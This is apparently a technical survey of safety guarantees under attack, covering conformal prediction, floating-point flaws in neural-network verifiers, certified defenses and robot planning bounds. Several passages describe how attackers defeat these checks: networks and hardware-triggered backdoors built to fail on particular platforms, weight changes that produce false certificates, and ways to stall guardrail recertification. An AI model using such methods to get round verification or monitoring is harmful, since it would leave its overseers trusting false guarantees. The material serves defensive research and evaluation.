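In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrated image classifiers on attacked images, with a target of 90% coverage. Their attack calculates in a single step how to change each pixel value to increase the model's error. They also used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, when the calibration attack changed pixel values by 8/255 of their full range.

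| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test attack of 8/255 | Average set size, test attack of 8/255 | Coverage, test attack of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 8.0 | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 90.7% | 4.4 | 93.6% |
| 8/255 | 91.4% | 2.7 | 91.3% |
| 12/255 | 90.0% | 1.1 | 70.7% |
| 16/255 | 90.3% | 1.5 | 67.1% |

Without adversarial training, the sets contained eight of the ten labels on average. Training on attacks of 12/255 reduced the average to 1.1 labels, with coverage exactly on target, but coverage fell to 70.7% when the test attack was four times weaker.

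An attacker who may change pixels by up to 8/255 may also change them by only 2/255. Qian and Xing report that their results match a theory in which coverage declines as the test attack grows stronger, but in the last two rows coverage rises with attack strength. These models probably learned to recognise traces of the strong one-step attack and did not become robust. The small prediction sets in those rows are therefore weak evidence of safety, and a search that adapts to the model might reduce coverage further.

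### Limiting the attacker's influence on the score

An engineer doesn't need to predict the attack if they limit how much any permitted attack can change the score. Li did this by removing every feature that the attacker could change, directly or indirectly. For example, if an attacker controls a packet count, the packet rate, which depends on it, must also be removed. A program found these dependent features by randomly altering the controlled ones and recording what else changed.

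On RT-IoT2022, the 20-try attack reduced coverage to below 1% for detectors that used all the features. With only five features left, none of 180 rounds of attack changed the detector's input, so coverage did not change. Removing the other features lowered accuracy on clean traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%, depending on the model. When Li removed only the directly controlled features and kept the dependent ones, the attack reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 point.

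This guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited knowledge, but only if the list of safe features is right. The five remaining features include connection duration, which an attacker might be able to increase by sending packets slowly. The guarantee would then rest on a false assumption.

Removing features makes less sense for images, where an attacker may change any pixel. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) instead build networks whose outputs can never change by more than the image does. They convert each output to a score with an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most 1/(4T), where the engineer chooses T. An attacker who moves the image by a distance ε can therefore raise the score by at most ε/(4T), which is the margin to add to the threshold. A larger T makes the margin smaller, but it also brings the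 scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the new method produced sets of 111 labels on average with a budget of ε = 0.02. The sets included the true label 97.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. A competing method that averages over 1,024 noisy copies of each image returned all 1,000 labels every time and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the new method.

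A set of 111 labels still rules out some labels, but it is too large for most purposes, even with a tiny budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.02 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by about 5 levels out of 255. Massena and colleagues leave larger budgets to future work.

### Two flaws in a robust method

The guarantee for the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues can fail even when its assumptions hold, because the proof covers an exact average over random noise, which the program only estimates.

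Yan and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 with RSCP+. According to Massena and colleagues, the algorithm corrects each score for possible error in the estimated average and adjusts the calibration threshold to account for the small chance that this correction is too small.

The repair can make the sets useless, as a rough calculation shows. With 256 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average at about 12 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. If the uncorrected method includes every label whose average probability is at least 9%, a 12-point correction lowers that threshold below zero, so the set has to include every label. Using 10,000 copies would reduce the correction to about 2 points but would require running the model 10,000 times for each image.

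Massena and colleagues found a separate mistake in another theorem by Gendler and colleagues, which gives a minimum coverage under attack for an engineer who keeps the ordinary threshold. In the stopping-distance example, 70 of the 99 calibration errors were small enough to stay below the threshold after an attack, so by the theorem, coverage under attack is at least 70%. But that count depends on which 99 cases the engineer drew. If the true share of such small errors were 65%, a sample could still contain 70 of them by chance. The 70% given earlier for this example is therefore an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum.

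To correct this mistake, the engineer counts such cases in a fresh data set and allows for sampling error. If 70 of 99 fresh cases passed, the guaranteed minimum for that budget would be about 62%, with 95% confidence. A later paper by other researchers had repeated the mistake, which could easily go unnoticed in an experiment because the estimate is usually close to the truth.

### Which shifts an engineer can repair

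Reweighting gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the deployment cases. It takes less effort than collecting new labels, but in Li's experiments it left coverage below the 95% target on all three data sets. It works badly when almost no clean cases resemble the attacker's traffic. On RT-IoT2022, with larger changes, three runs of the same procedure gave coverage of 16%, 64% and 73%.

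Reweighting cannot help against the false peers. The questions are the same before and after the attack, so every calibration question gets a weight of one. An engineer could treat the dialogue as part of the input, but the attacker can change the dialogue after seeing the weights.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of shift more directly. They studied selective predictors, which answer a request only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise pass it on. Their certificates cover precision, the share of answered requests that the system gets right, usually with a target of 90%. In this experiment, the system had to work out what users wanted, and some requests were outside its scope.

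When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data can correct this if the engineer knows the new share. For example, if out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of that data, each would get a weight of 30/6.25 = 4.8, and each ordinary request would get about 0.75. With exact weights, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests.

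Another experiment changed the relation between requests and correct outcomes but left the requests themselves the same. The inputs then contain no sign of the shift, so reweighting cannot correct for it and the engineer needs new labels. With a 5% shift, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. With a 10% shift, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

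New certificates may also require a lot of labelled data. Suppose the system's true error rate is 5% and the certificate must show that the rate is below 10%. Priye and colleagues calculate that, for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, a single group of requests needs 179 answered cases. With 50 groups, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. An attacker could therefore block recertification by raising the error rate close to the limit without exceeding it.

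Even without a shift, a strict precision target can make a guardrail block nearly everything. Priye and colleagues tested a guardrail on an agent's calls to outside software. It allowed every call at a precision target of 70% but blocked nearly all of them at 90%. A stronger classifier, which decided which online comments to block, still handled a large share of cases at 90%.

### A shift that nobody chose

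Coverage can also collapse without an attack. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks from a company's supply chain, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic with a 90% coverage target, and tested them on data from after July 2020.

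All eight tasks went through the same disruption, but coverage losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms, but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office that handled an order. The worst-affected models relied heavily on a single feature. In two of the three worst cases this was a document number, and very few of the old numbers appeared in the new data. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, so they could not identify the ones about to fail. In a comparison using only pre-pandemic data, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller.

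Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each case, recovered between 47 and 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but the prediction sets were still usable on only one of them. On another, which had 459 possible labels, the sets contained between 74% and 89% of the labels.

An adversary can do more damage than the pandemic did by choosing which model to disrupt. The pandemic caused an average loss of about 34 points across the eight tasks, but an adversary able to cause the same disruption in one task would choose payment terms and cause a loss of 77. Choosing the target also mattered in the experiments with language models, where the same kind of attack caused a 40-point loss on chosen questions and a 14-point loss on random ones. Unlike the pandemic, an attacker can also respond when an engineer recalibrates, by starting a new search if they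 can query the recalibrated system.

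## Experiments on verified neural networks run on different hardware and software

Conformal methods allow a stated share of errors, whereas a neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network makes none in a given region of inputs. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks do not use. Since 2020, researchers have found several ways to exploit this difference, and the damage depends heavily on whether the attacker also supplied the network.

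### What a verifier proves

Verifiers for image classifiers usually try to prove robustness, which means that the network gives every image within a distance ε of a given image x the same label as x. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that lacks this property, and complete if it certifies every image that has it.

A simple method uses the margin, which is the score of the network's chosen label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, the label stays the same throughout the region when the margin at x is greater than L × ε for every rival. With a margin of 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so the image gets a certificate. Other verifiers pass intervals through the network layer by layer, or solve an optimisation problem, which can take very long for large networks.

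### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most network weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits (53 in the 64-bit format and 24 in the 32-bit format). In the 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies exactly halfway between them. The default rule rounds to the nearest number and settles ties in favour of the one whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 2⁵³. Working from left to right,

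2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives this example for a computer that always rounds down, and the results are the same. Precision also affects the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

A network computes thousands of long sums, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a matrix calculation that amounts to adding 10,000 copies of 0.0001. The exact answer is 1, but Nvidia's A100 graphics processor gave 0.99999994 and its H100 gave 0.99999905.

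Szász and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its results hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed program could produce. Interval arithmetic is theoretically sound because it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at each step, but it can still be practically unsound. For example, if a verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, every step is exact and its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed program that adds the same numbers in a different order, as (2⁵³ + 1) + 1, gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

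The problem disappears if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of addition as the deployed program. But a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run. The verifier would then have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

### Networks built to fail on some platforms

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added hidden components that change its behavior depending on the platform. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version had high accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and low accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic.

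Three other versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. The researchers tested them in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. Changing only the batch size could change the outcome. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

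They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them.

| What triggers the failure | Where the network failed | Verifier configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the chosen precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
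| Order, hardest to detect | None of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

All ten configurations caught the easiest ordering case because the usual left-to-right order already involves rounding. The verifiers widened their intervals at each rounding step, and the widened intervals included the output that triggers the failure. In the hardest case, the usual order involves no rounding, as with (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, so the interval does not show that another order would produce a different result. Szász and colleagues regard the four successes in the harder case as accidents, since those verifiers may have used wider intervals or a different order.

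The precision case is the more worrying failure because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common and the network actually failed. The hardest ordering case shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee, but no tested platform added the numbers in an order that triggered the failure.

### When the adversary controls only the inputs or the platform

An operator who trains the network in-house faces a weaker adversary. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist small changes to the image, then attacked MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched within the certified distance of the darkened image for one that the network labelled differently when run.

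The experiment covered 64 images and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them: 16 of 160 on MNIST and 66 of 160 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd method, which is faster but less precise than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

This attacker has to choose the certified image as well as the altered one, and most images are not so close to the limit. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that overestimates how far the output can move. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so the overestimation protected it from this attack. That protection failed when they designed a network specifically to defeat CROWN.

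*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared the two adversaries more directly. It tested a certifier that uses the margin test, computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At commonly used distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, the search found none among the ordinary test images.

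Murray next changed the networks' weights in a way that barely matters in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding error. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, at least 204 were false (2.5%), and on CIFAR-10 at least 370 were (7.9%). These are minimum counts because the search could have missed some.

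A supplier can also target particular hardware. Möller and colleagues altered three common vision models so that a chosen image received different labels on different Nvidia processors. They succeeded at least 94% of the time for almost every pair of processors, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack leaves the chosen image almost on the boundary between two labels, so a verifier probably could not certify it at any useful distance. One further training step on clean data removed at least 94% of these backdoors, but an operator who retrains the network has to verify it again because its weights have changed.

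Someone who controls only the platform can change the rounding but cannot make the network unusually sensitive to it. Rounding still has a measurable effect on language models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang, a program that serves language models, altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Any user can change the load by sending enough requests, but choosing which answers change would be much harder.

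### Verifying the deployed computation

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, each already known to satisfy or violate the stated property. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and the wrong one in 3%, so about a fifth of their definite verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

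Murray instead keeps the proof in exact arithmetic and adds an allowance for rounding. The new test requires

margin − L × ε − E > 0,

where E limits the total effect of rounding at x and at any other image within ε. In the earlier example, the margin of 5 can fall by 3, so E must be less than 2. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the main part of the rounding error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. With n = 1,000, that is 0.006%. The certifier applies limits of this kind at every layer and also checks that no number becomes too large to store.

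This limit on the rounding error holds at a stated precision for every order of addition, which resolves the objection about ordering that Szász and colleagues raised. A network that relies on very large numbers cancelling out has a large E and therefore gets no certificate. Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates found earlier and issued no certificates for the altered networks.

The table shows the downside for networks that nobody had tampered with. In the last column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the network reduce E before deployment.

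| Test data | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each certificate takes a few milliseconds, but the method covers only a narrow class of networks. The implementation handles fully connected networks with simple activation functions, and the theory does not cover hardware-specific routines that combine several operations. The method certifies nothing with 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large models. The machine-checked proof also assumes one fixed order of addition, and the Python program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof.

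Murray compares this certifier with ERAN, which also allows for floating-point rounding. ERAN's 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of five networks. In the tests by Szász and colleagues, ERAN's DeepPoly and DeepZ methods were among those that missed the precision case and the hardest ordering case. Since ERAN is supposed to cover rounding, these misses count as failures of the proof or its implementation.

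### Fixed-point arithmetic and deterministic execution

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Addition is then exact in any order, as long as the total stays within range. With 64-bit integers, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in whatever order the computer combines the terms. Jia and Rinard recommend restricting weights and intermediate values in this way so that the verifier and the running network agree exactly. The engineer has to train or convert the network to use coarser values, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about making such networks robust.

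Deterministic execution keeps floating-point numbers but fixes the order in which the computer adds them. It used to be much slower than normal execution. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a fixed order made one matrix multiplication 63% slower, and that a single request for deterministic output cut a server's total throughput by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had a system that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in existing software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its deterministic routines as minimal.

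Some of the existing deterministic modes are not fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied how two serving programs batched requests, divided up prompts and reused earlier results. All four deterministic configurations sometimes gave different output scores for the same text on Gemma3-4B, but three of the four gave matching scores every time on Llama3.1-8B. Their own serving program, also called Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that such changes do not affect the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is slower than the normal modes, and its proof relies on an unverified compiler.

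Deterministic execution leaves a verifier only one order of addition to follow, but it does not make the network robust. Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong answer. A network built to fail in 32-bit arithmetic would fail every time. The verifier's guarantee lasts until someone changes the hardware or software, after which the engineer must verify the network again.

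*TAO* (2025) accepts results that differ within a tolerance for each operation. This lets a customer check that a provider ran the right model without slowing the model down. The approach is less suitable for robustness guarantees, because an adversary could design a network in which a difference within the tolerance changes the label.

### Certified images with the wrong label

An attacker can change the image by more than the certified distance without changing the arithmetic. The distance is the total of the changes in pixel values, which is a poor measure of what people notice. Slightly darker shading across a whole photograph can add up to a large distance and still look natural.

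In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used smooth changes of this kind to make classifiers give a wrong label with a valid certificate. One target was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies a larger distance when more of the copies agree. For every original image that the classifier labelled, the most flexible form of the attack found an altered version that the classifier mislabelled.

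On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified distances on average than the originals at all four noise levels (for example, 0.65 compared with 0.47), so an operator could not have filtered them out by trusting only large certificates. On ImageNet, that filter would have helped at the two higher noise levels, where the altered images averaged 0.38 and 0.64, compared with 0.61 and 1.04 for the originals.

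Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks that use interval methods to certify changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. On nine small networks, an average of 46% of the altered images were certified with a wrong label, while 42% of the original images were certified with the right one. At 8/255, the figures were 33% and 28%.

The theorem remains true in all these cases. It guarantees that images close to the altered one have the same label, but not that the label is correct. The operator cares about every image that a person would regard as unchanged, and the certified region covers only some of them. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the theorem guarantees the wrong property.

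Certificates can make an attack more efficient. A certificate shows that no image within a certain distance has a different label, so an attacker can skip that region and search further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack using this information found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median change was over 10% smaller.

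## Experiments with robots and vehicles

Engineers usually want a robot's safety guarantee to cover a whole run, such as a drone's flight across a room, whereas a verifier for an image classifier checks one image at a time. Researchers have tested several such whole-run guarantees in simulation and a few on real machines. Most tests involve changed conditions or surroundings that react to the robot, and only a few involve an attack.

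### The PAC-Bayes bound

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) bounds the average loss of a learned policy in environments it was not trained on. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the bound holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Before looking at any training environments, the engineer chooses a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over possible policies. Training produces a second distribution, P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

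expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) under P. It is zero if training leaves P equal to the prior P₀, and it grows as P concentrates on policies that had little probability under P₀. The bound must include this penalty because a policy chosen for its good results in N environments may do well only in those N.

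Suppose the engineer has 50 policies and a prior that weights them equally. Keeping the prior gives a divergence of 0, and putting all the probability on one policy gives ln 50, or 3.9. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 6.6 percentage points in the first case and 8.0 in the second, so picking the best of the 50 policies adds only 1.4 points. With N = 100, the penalties are about 19 and 24 points. The bound is valid for any prior, but a poor one gives a large penalty.

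The guarantee assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments.

### Guaranteed and measured failure rates

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated ground vehicle that drove at constant speed through a field of 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The vehicle had 20 distance readings and 50 simple steering policies. The table compares the guaranteed maximum crash rate, which holds with 99% probability, with the crash rate in 100,000 further environments. The guaranteed rates come from a tighter version of the formula, solved numerically.

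| Training environments | Guaranteed maximum crash rate | Measured crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The measured crash rate stayed within every bound. Training in more environments brought the bound closer to the measured rate but barely changed how often the vehicle crashed. The bound does not apply when an adversary chooses where to place the cylinders.

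The method also works for neural networks, with a looser bound. A simulated robot arm trained to grasp 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained without the penalty succeeded on 78.0% and had no guarantee.

In a hardware test, a small drone flew around obstacles in a netted area. Its policy came from 1,000 simulated environments and had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights, which fits the guarantee but can't confirm it, because that result is also compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The guarantee covers environments drawn from the simulator, so the flights mainly tested whether the simulator was realistic. The drone carried no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would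 have measured.

### When the obstacles get bigger

Majumdar and colleagues extended the bound to every distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most B. If the failure rate under the training distribution is c, an adversary with this budget can raise it to c′ only if

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

In the test, the training environments had mostly thin cylinders, and the deployment environments had cylinders of all permitted sizes in equal proportions. This shift raised the average radius from 49 to 60 centimetres and corresponds to a budget of B = 0.0819. With that budget, an adversary can raise a failure rate from 1% to about 7%, or from 7% to about 19%. An adversary that always chose the same environment out of 10,000 would need a budget of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, which is more than 100 times as large.

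With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed maximum crash rate under any permitted shift was 19.7%. The vehicle crashed in 8.2% of the environments with bigger cylinders. An ordinary policy had crashed in 5.4% of the original environments. The bound is loose partly because it covers the worst distribution within the budget, which the researchers did not search for. They could calculate B only because they had designed both distributions.

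### Wind chosen by an adversary

*Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) lets an adversary choose the disturbance to the robot's motion, such as wind, up to a maximum strength. The engineer first prepares a library of short manoeuvres and computes a funnel for each one, which is a region containing every state the robot could reach under any permitted disturbance. The robot may follow one manoeuvre with another only if the end of the first funnel lies inside the start of the next, so no permitted disturbance can push it out of the chain of funnels.

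During training, a run counts as a failure if any part of the chain of funnels touches an obstacle, even if the robot itself would have missed it. For example, if a drone is 0.3 metres wide and the wind can push it up to 0.4 metres to either side, the funnel is 1.1 metres wide, and trying to fly through a narrower gap counts as a crash. The cost counted this way is never lower than the true cost, so a PAC-Bayes bound on it covers every permitted disturbance at once.

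Gurgen and colleagues demonstrated the method in two simulations, one of a vehicle on a five-lane highway and one of a drone flying past obstacles in wind. The drone's guarantee covers the worst-case wind, but it holds only on average over obstacle courses. The adversary may choose gusts to suit a particular course, but the course must come from the training distribution. The funnels, which bound where the robot can go when disturbed, also require a correct model of the robot's dynamics and a correct limit on the disturbance. A gust above the limit can push the drone out of its funnel.

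### Training on generated environments

An engineer can also try to improve the policy itself by training it on difficult environments. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presents DRAGEN, a method that creates such environments automatically.

DRAGEN uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an environment into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. A third network predicts from the list how badly the current policy will perform. Starting from the list for a known environment, DRAGEN changes the numbers step by step in the direction that most worsens the predicted performance, with a penalty for moving far. It then turns the new list back into an environment, adds it to the training set and retrains the policy. In the experiments, this cycle ran 30 times.

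Working in the latent space makes the new environments more realistic. Random changes to the surface of a mug mostly produce damaged mugs, whereas a small move in the latent space can produce a mug with a narrower opening. Ren and Majumdar also limit how fast the predicted cost can change across the space, so that distance reflects differences that matter for the task. Performance was worse without this limit in every test that compared the two versions.

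In one task, a policy had to swing up a pendulum and balance it using images from a camera mounted on the pendulum. The camera faced a picture with a coloured landmark. A score of 1 matches a policy that knows the pendulum's true position. DRAGEN beat the best alternative by 0.05 to 0.07 in all four tests where the landmark was moved or resized. Its score still fell from 0.86 on the training pictures to 0.43 when the landmark was closer to the centre.

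The researchers trained grasping policies in simulation, then tested three policies from each method on a real arm, using 40 common objects.

| Source of extra training objects | Successful grasps out of 120 |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 116 |
| EGAD, an existing set of difficult objects | 109 |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 108 |
| None | 101 |

DRAGEN reduced the number of failures, but it doesn't provide a certificate. Its mathematical bound applies to the predicted cost, and the prediction network can be wrong. The search can also miss the worst environment, and the autoencoder may be unable to produce some real environments. Policies from every method whose failures the paper pictures, including DRAGEN, failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper.

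Making the simulated adversary too strong can produce a worse policy. In one pendulum task, a policy trained without generated pictures scored 0.73. The score rose to 0.84 when each step raised the predicted cost by 20% of its range, but fell to 0.51 when each step raised it by 50%, because the generated environments became too hard for the policy to learn from.

### A pedestrian who reacts to the car

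In the experiments above, the environment does not depend on what the robot does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested a simulated car with a pedestrian who reacts to it. Their safety margin includes the allowance M described earlier, which covers the pedestrian's reaction to a change in the car's plan.

In the simulation's units, the pedestrian normally walks at a speed of 0.5. The pedestrian also moves away from the car, with an extra speed of 0.1 when they are 3 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The car's prediction deliberately leaves out this reaction. At every step, the car must stay at least 0.8 plus a radius r from the predicted position. The aim is for the pedestrian to stay within r of the prediction the whole time in 90% of runs.

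The experiment runs in episodes. The car starts with a very large radius, carries out its plan 1,000 times, and measures the radius q that would have been large enough. It then sets a new radius and plans again. The methods differ in how they set the new radius.

A naive method uses q as the next radius. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius had settled. This happened because the first plan kept the car far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted, so the prediction errors were small. The method then chose a small radius, which let the car drive closer. The pedestrian reacted more strongly and left the predicted region.

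Using q + M as the next radius kept coverage at the 90% target throughout. The radius shrank from its large starting value and settled near 0.78, and the car's route became more efficient. Two methods that calibrated only once used radii of about 0.54. Their routes were even more efficient, but their coverage was close to zero.

### Lost coverage without a collision

Coverage fails whenever the pedestrian leaves the predicted region in any direction, but a crash occurs only if the pedestrian ends up in the car's path and neither can avoid the other in time. In this simulation the pedestrian moves away from the car, so some prediction errors make a collision less likely.

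In a second study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others, and no method caused a collision. The naive method also kept its coverage here, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside agents that did the same, so a change in the first quadcopter's plan hardly affected them. The measurements used 100 runs per episode, and no collisions in 100 runs gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3% on the collision rate under those conditions.

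The allowance for reactions still affected the result. Suppose that changing the radius by 1 metre can change the other quadcopters' paths by at most κ metres. When the radius shrinks from r to r′, the new one has to cover the measured q plus this possible change, so r′ = q + κ(r − r′), which gives

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 8 metres, q = 1.31 and κ = 0.6, the next radius is 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the radius had fallen to about 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than with any other method. The radius did eventually settle, but the proof that it will do so requires κ below 1/3 and therefore does not cover this experiment.

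The quadcopter also used a control filter, a program that overrides a learned controller when the controller's next action would be unsafe. For each neighbour, the filter computes a margin, which is the quadcopter's distance from the neighbour's predicted position minus both the collision distance and the radius. It then picks the action closest to the controller's choice that shrinks each margin by no more than a fixed share per step. If that share is 20%, a margin of 1 metre can fall to 0.8 metres after one step and 0.64 after two, but it never reaches zero.

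This calculation relies on a model of how the quadcopter moves. If the margin is 5 centimetres and a gust pushes the quadcopter 10 centimetres further than the model predicts, the margin becomes negative in one step. An engineer who expects deliberate disturbances would have to subtract the largest possible push from the margin, much as the funnels do. The experiment did not test this, because nobody tried to push the quadcopter off course.

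### Reactive is not the same as hostile

The allowance M covers only people's reaction to a change in the car's plan, up to the worst reaction the assumed limit permits. Once the plan settles, M is close to zero, and the method relies on people behaving as they did in the last 1,000 runs.

A hostile pedestrian could walk predictably through every calibration run, wait for the radius to shrink, and then step in front of the car. M would provide no protection because the plan would not have changed. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the pedestrian's intentions follow the same distribution in every episode. With a 90% target, many of the uncovered 10% of runs may be harmless among ordinary pedestrians, but a hostile pedestrian would try to turn each of them into a crash.

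### Planning with generated data for new conditions

Recalibrating after every change requires many runs under the new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of those runs with synthetic data. The vehicle first observes the traffic for a short time to measure one quantity that describes the conditions, which in the experiment was the average sideways speed of two other vehicles. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, then generates prediction errors typical of that speed. The planner uses these errors to compute a conformal threshold and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

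The researchers simulated a two-lane corridor under ten different conditions. They trained the diffusion model on five of these and kept the other five for testing. The target was again 90% coverage.

When the vehicle followed its first plan without correcting it, calibrating on old data led to frequent safety violations. Synthetic data without the extra margin also led to some violations. With the margin, the vehicle was almost always safe, and coverage reached the target under all ten conditions. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even for the methods whose coverage had fallen, because the vehicle could correct its course before a prediction error became dangerous.

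The guarantee depends on the margin being large enough, and the engineer needs some real data to set the margin. For a condition with no data, Rahaman and colleagues borrow data from the most similar conditions they have seen, which is reasonable if the effect of traffic changes smoothly. But an adversary can manipulate what the vehicle measures. For example, a driver could keep a steady course while the vehicle is watching and swerve afterwards, which would make the vehicle generate data for the wrong conditions.

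Planning may also be too slow for real-time use. It takes less than half a second per step on average with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough, but one step in their simulation represents only an eighth of a second.

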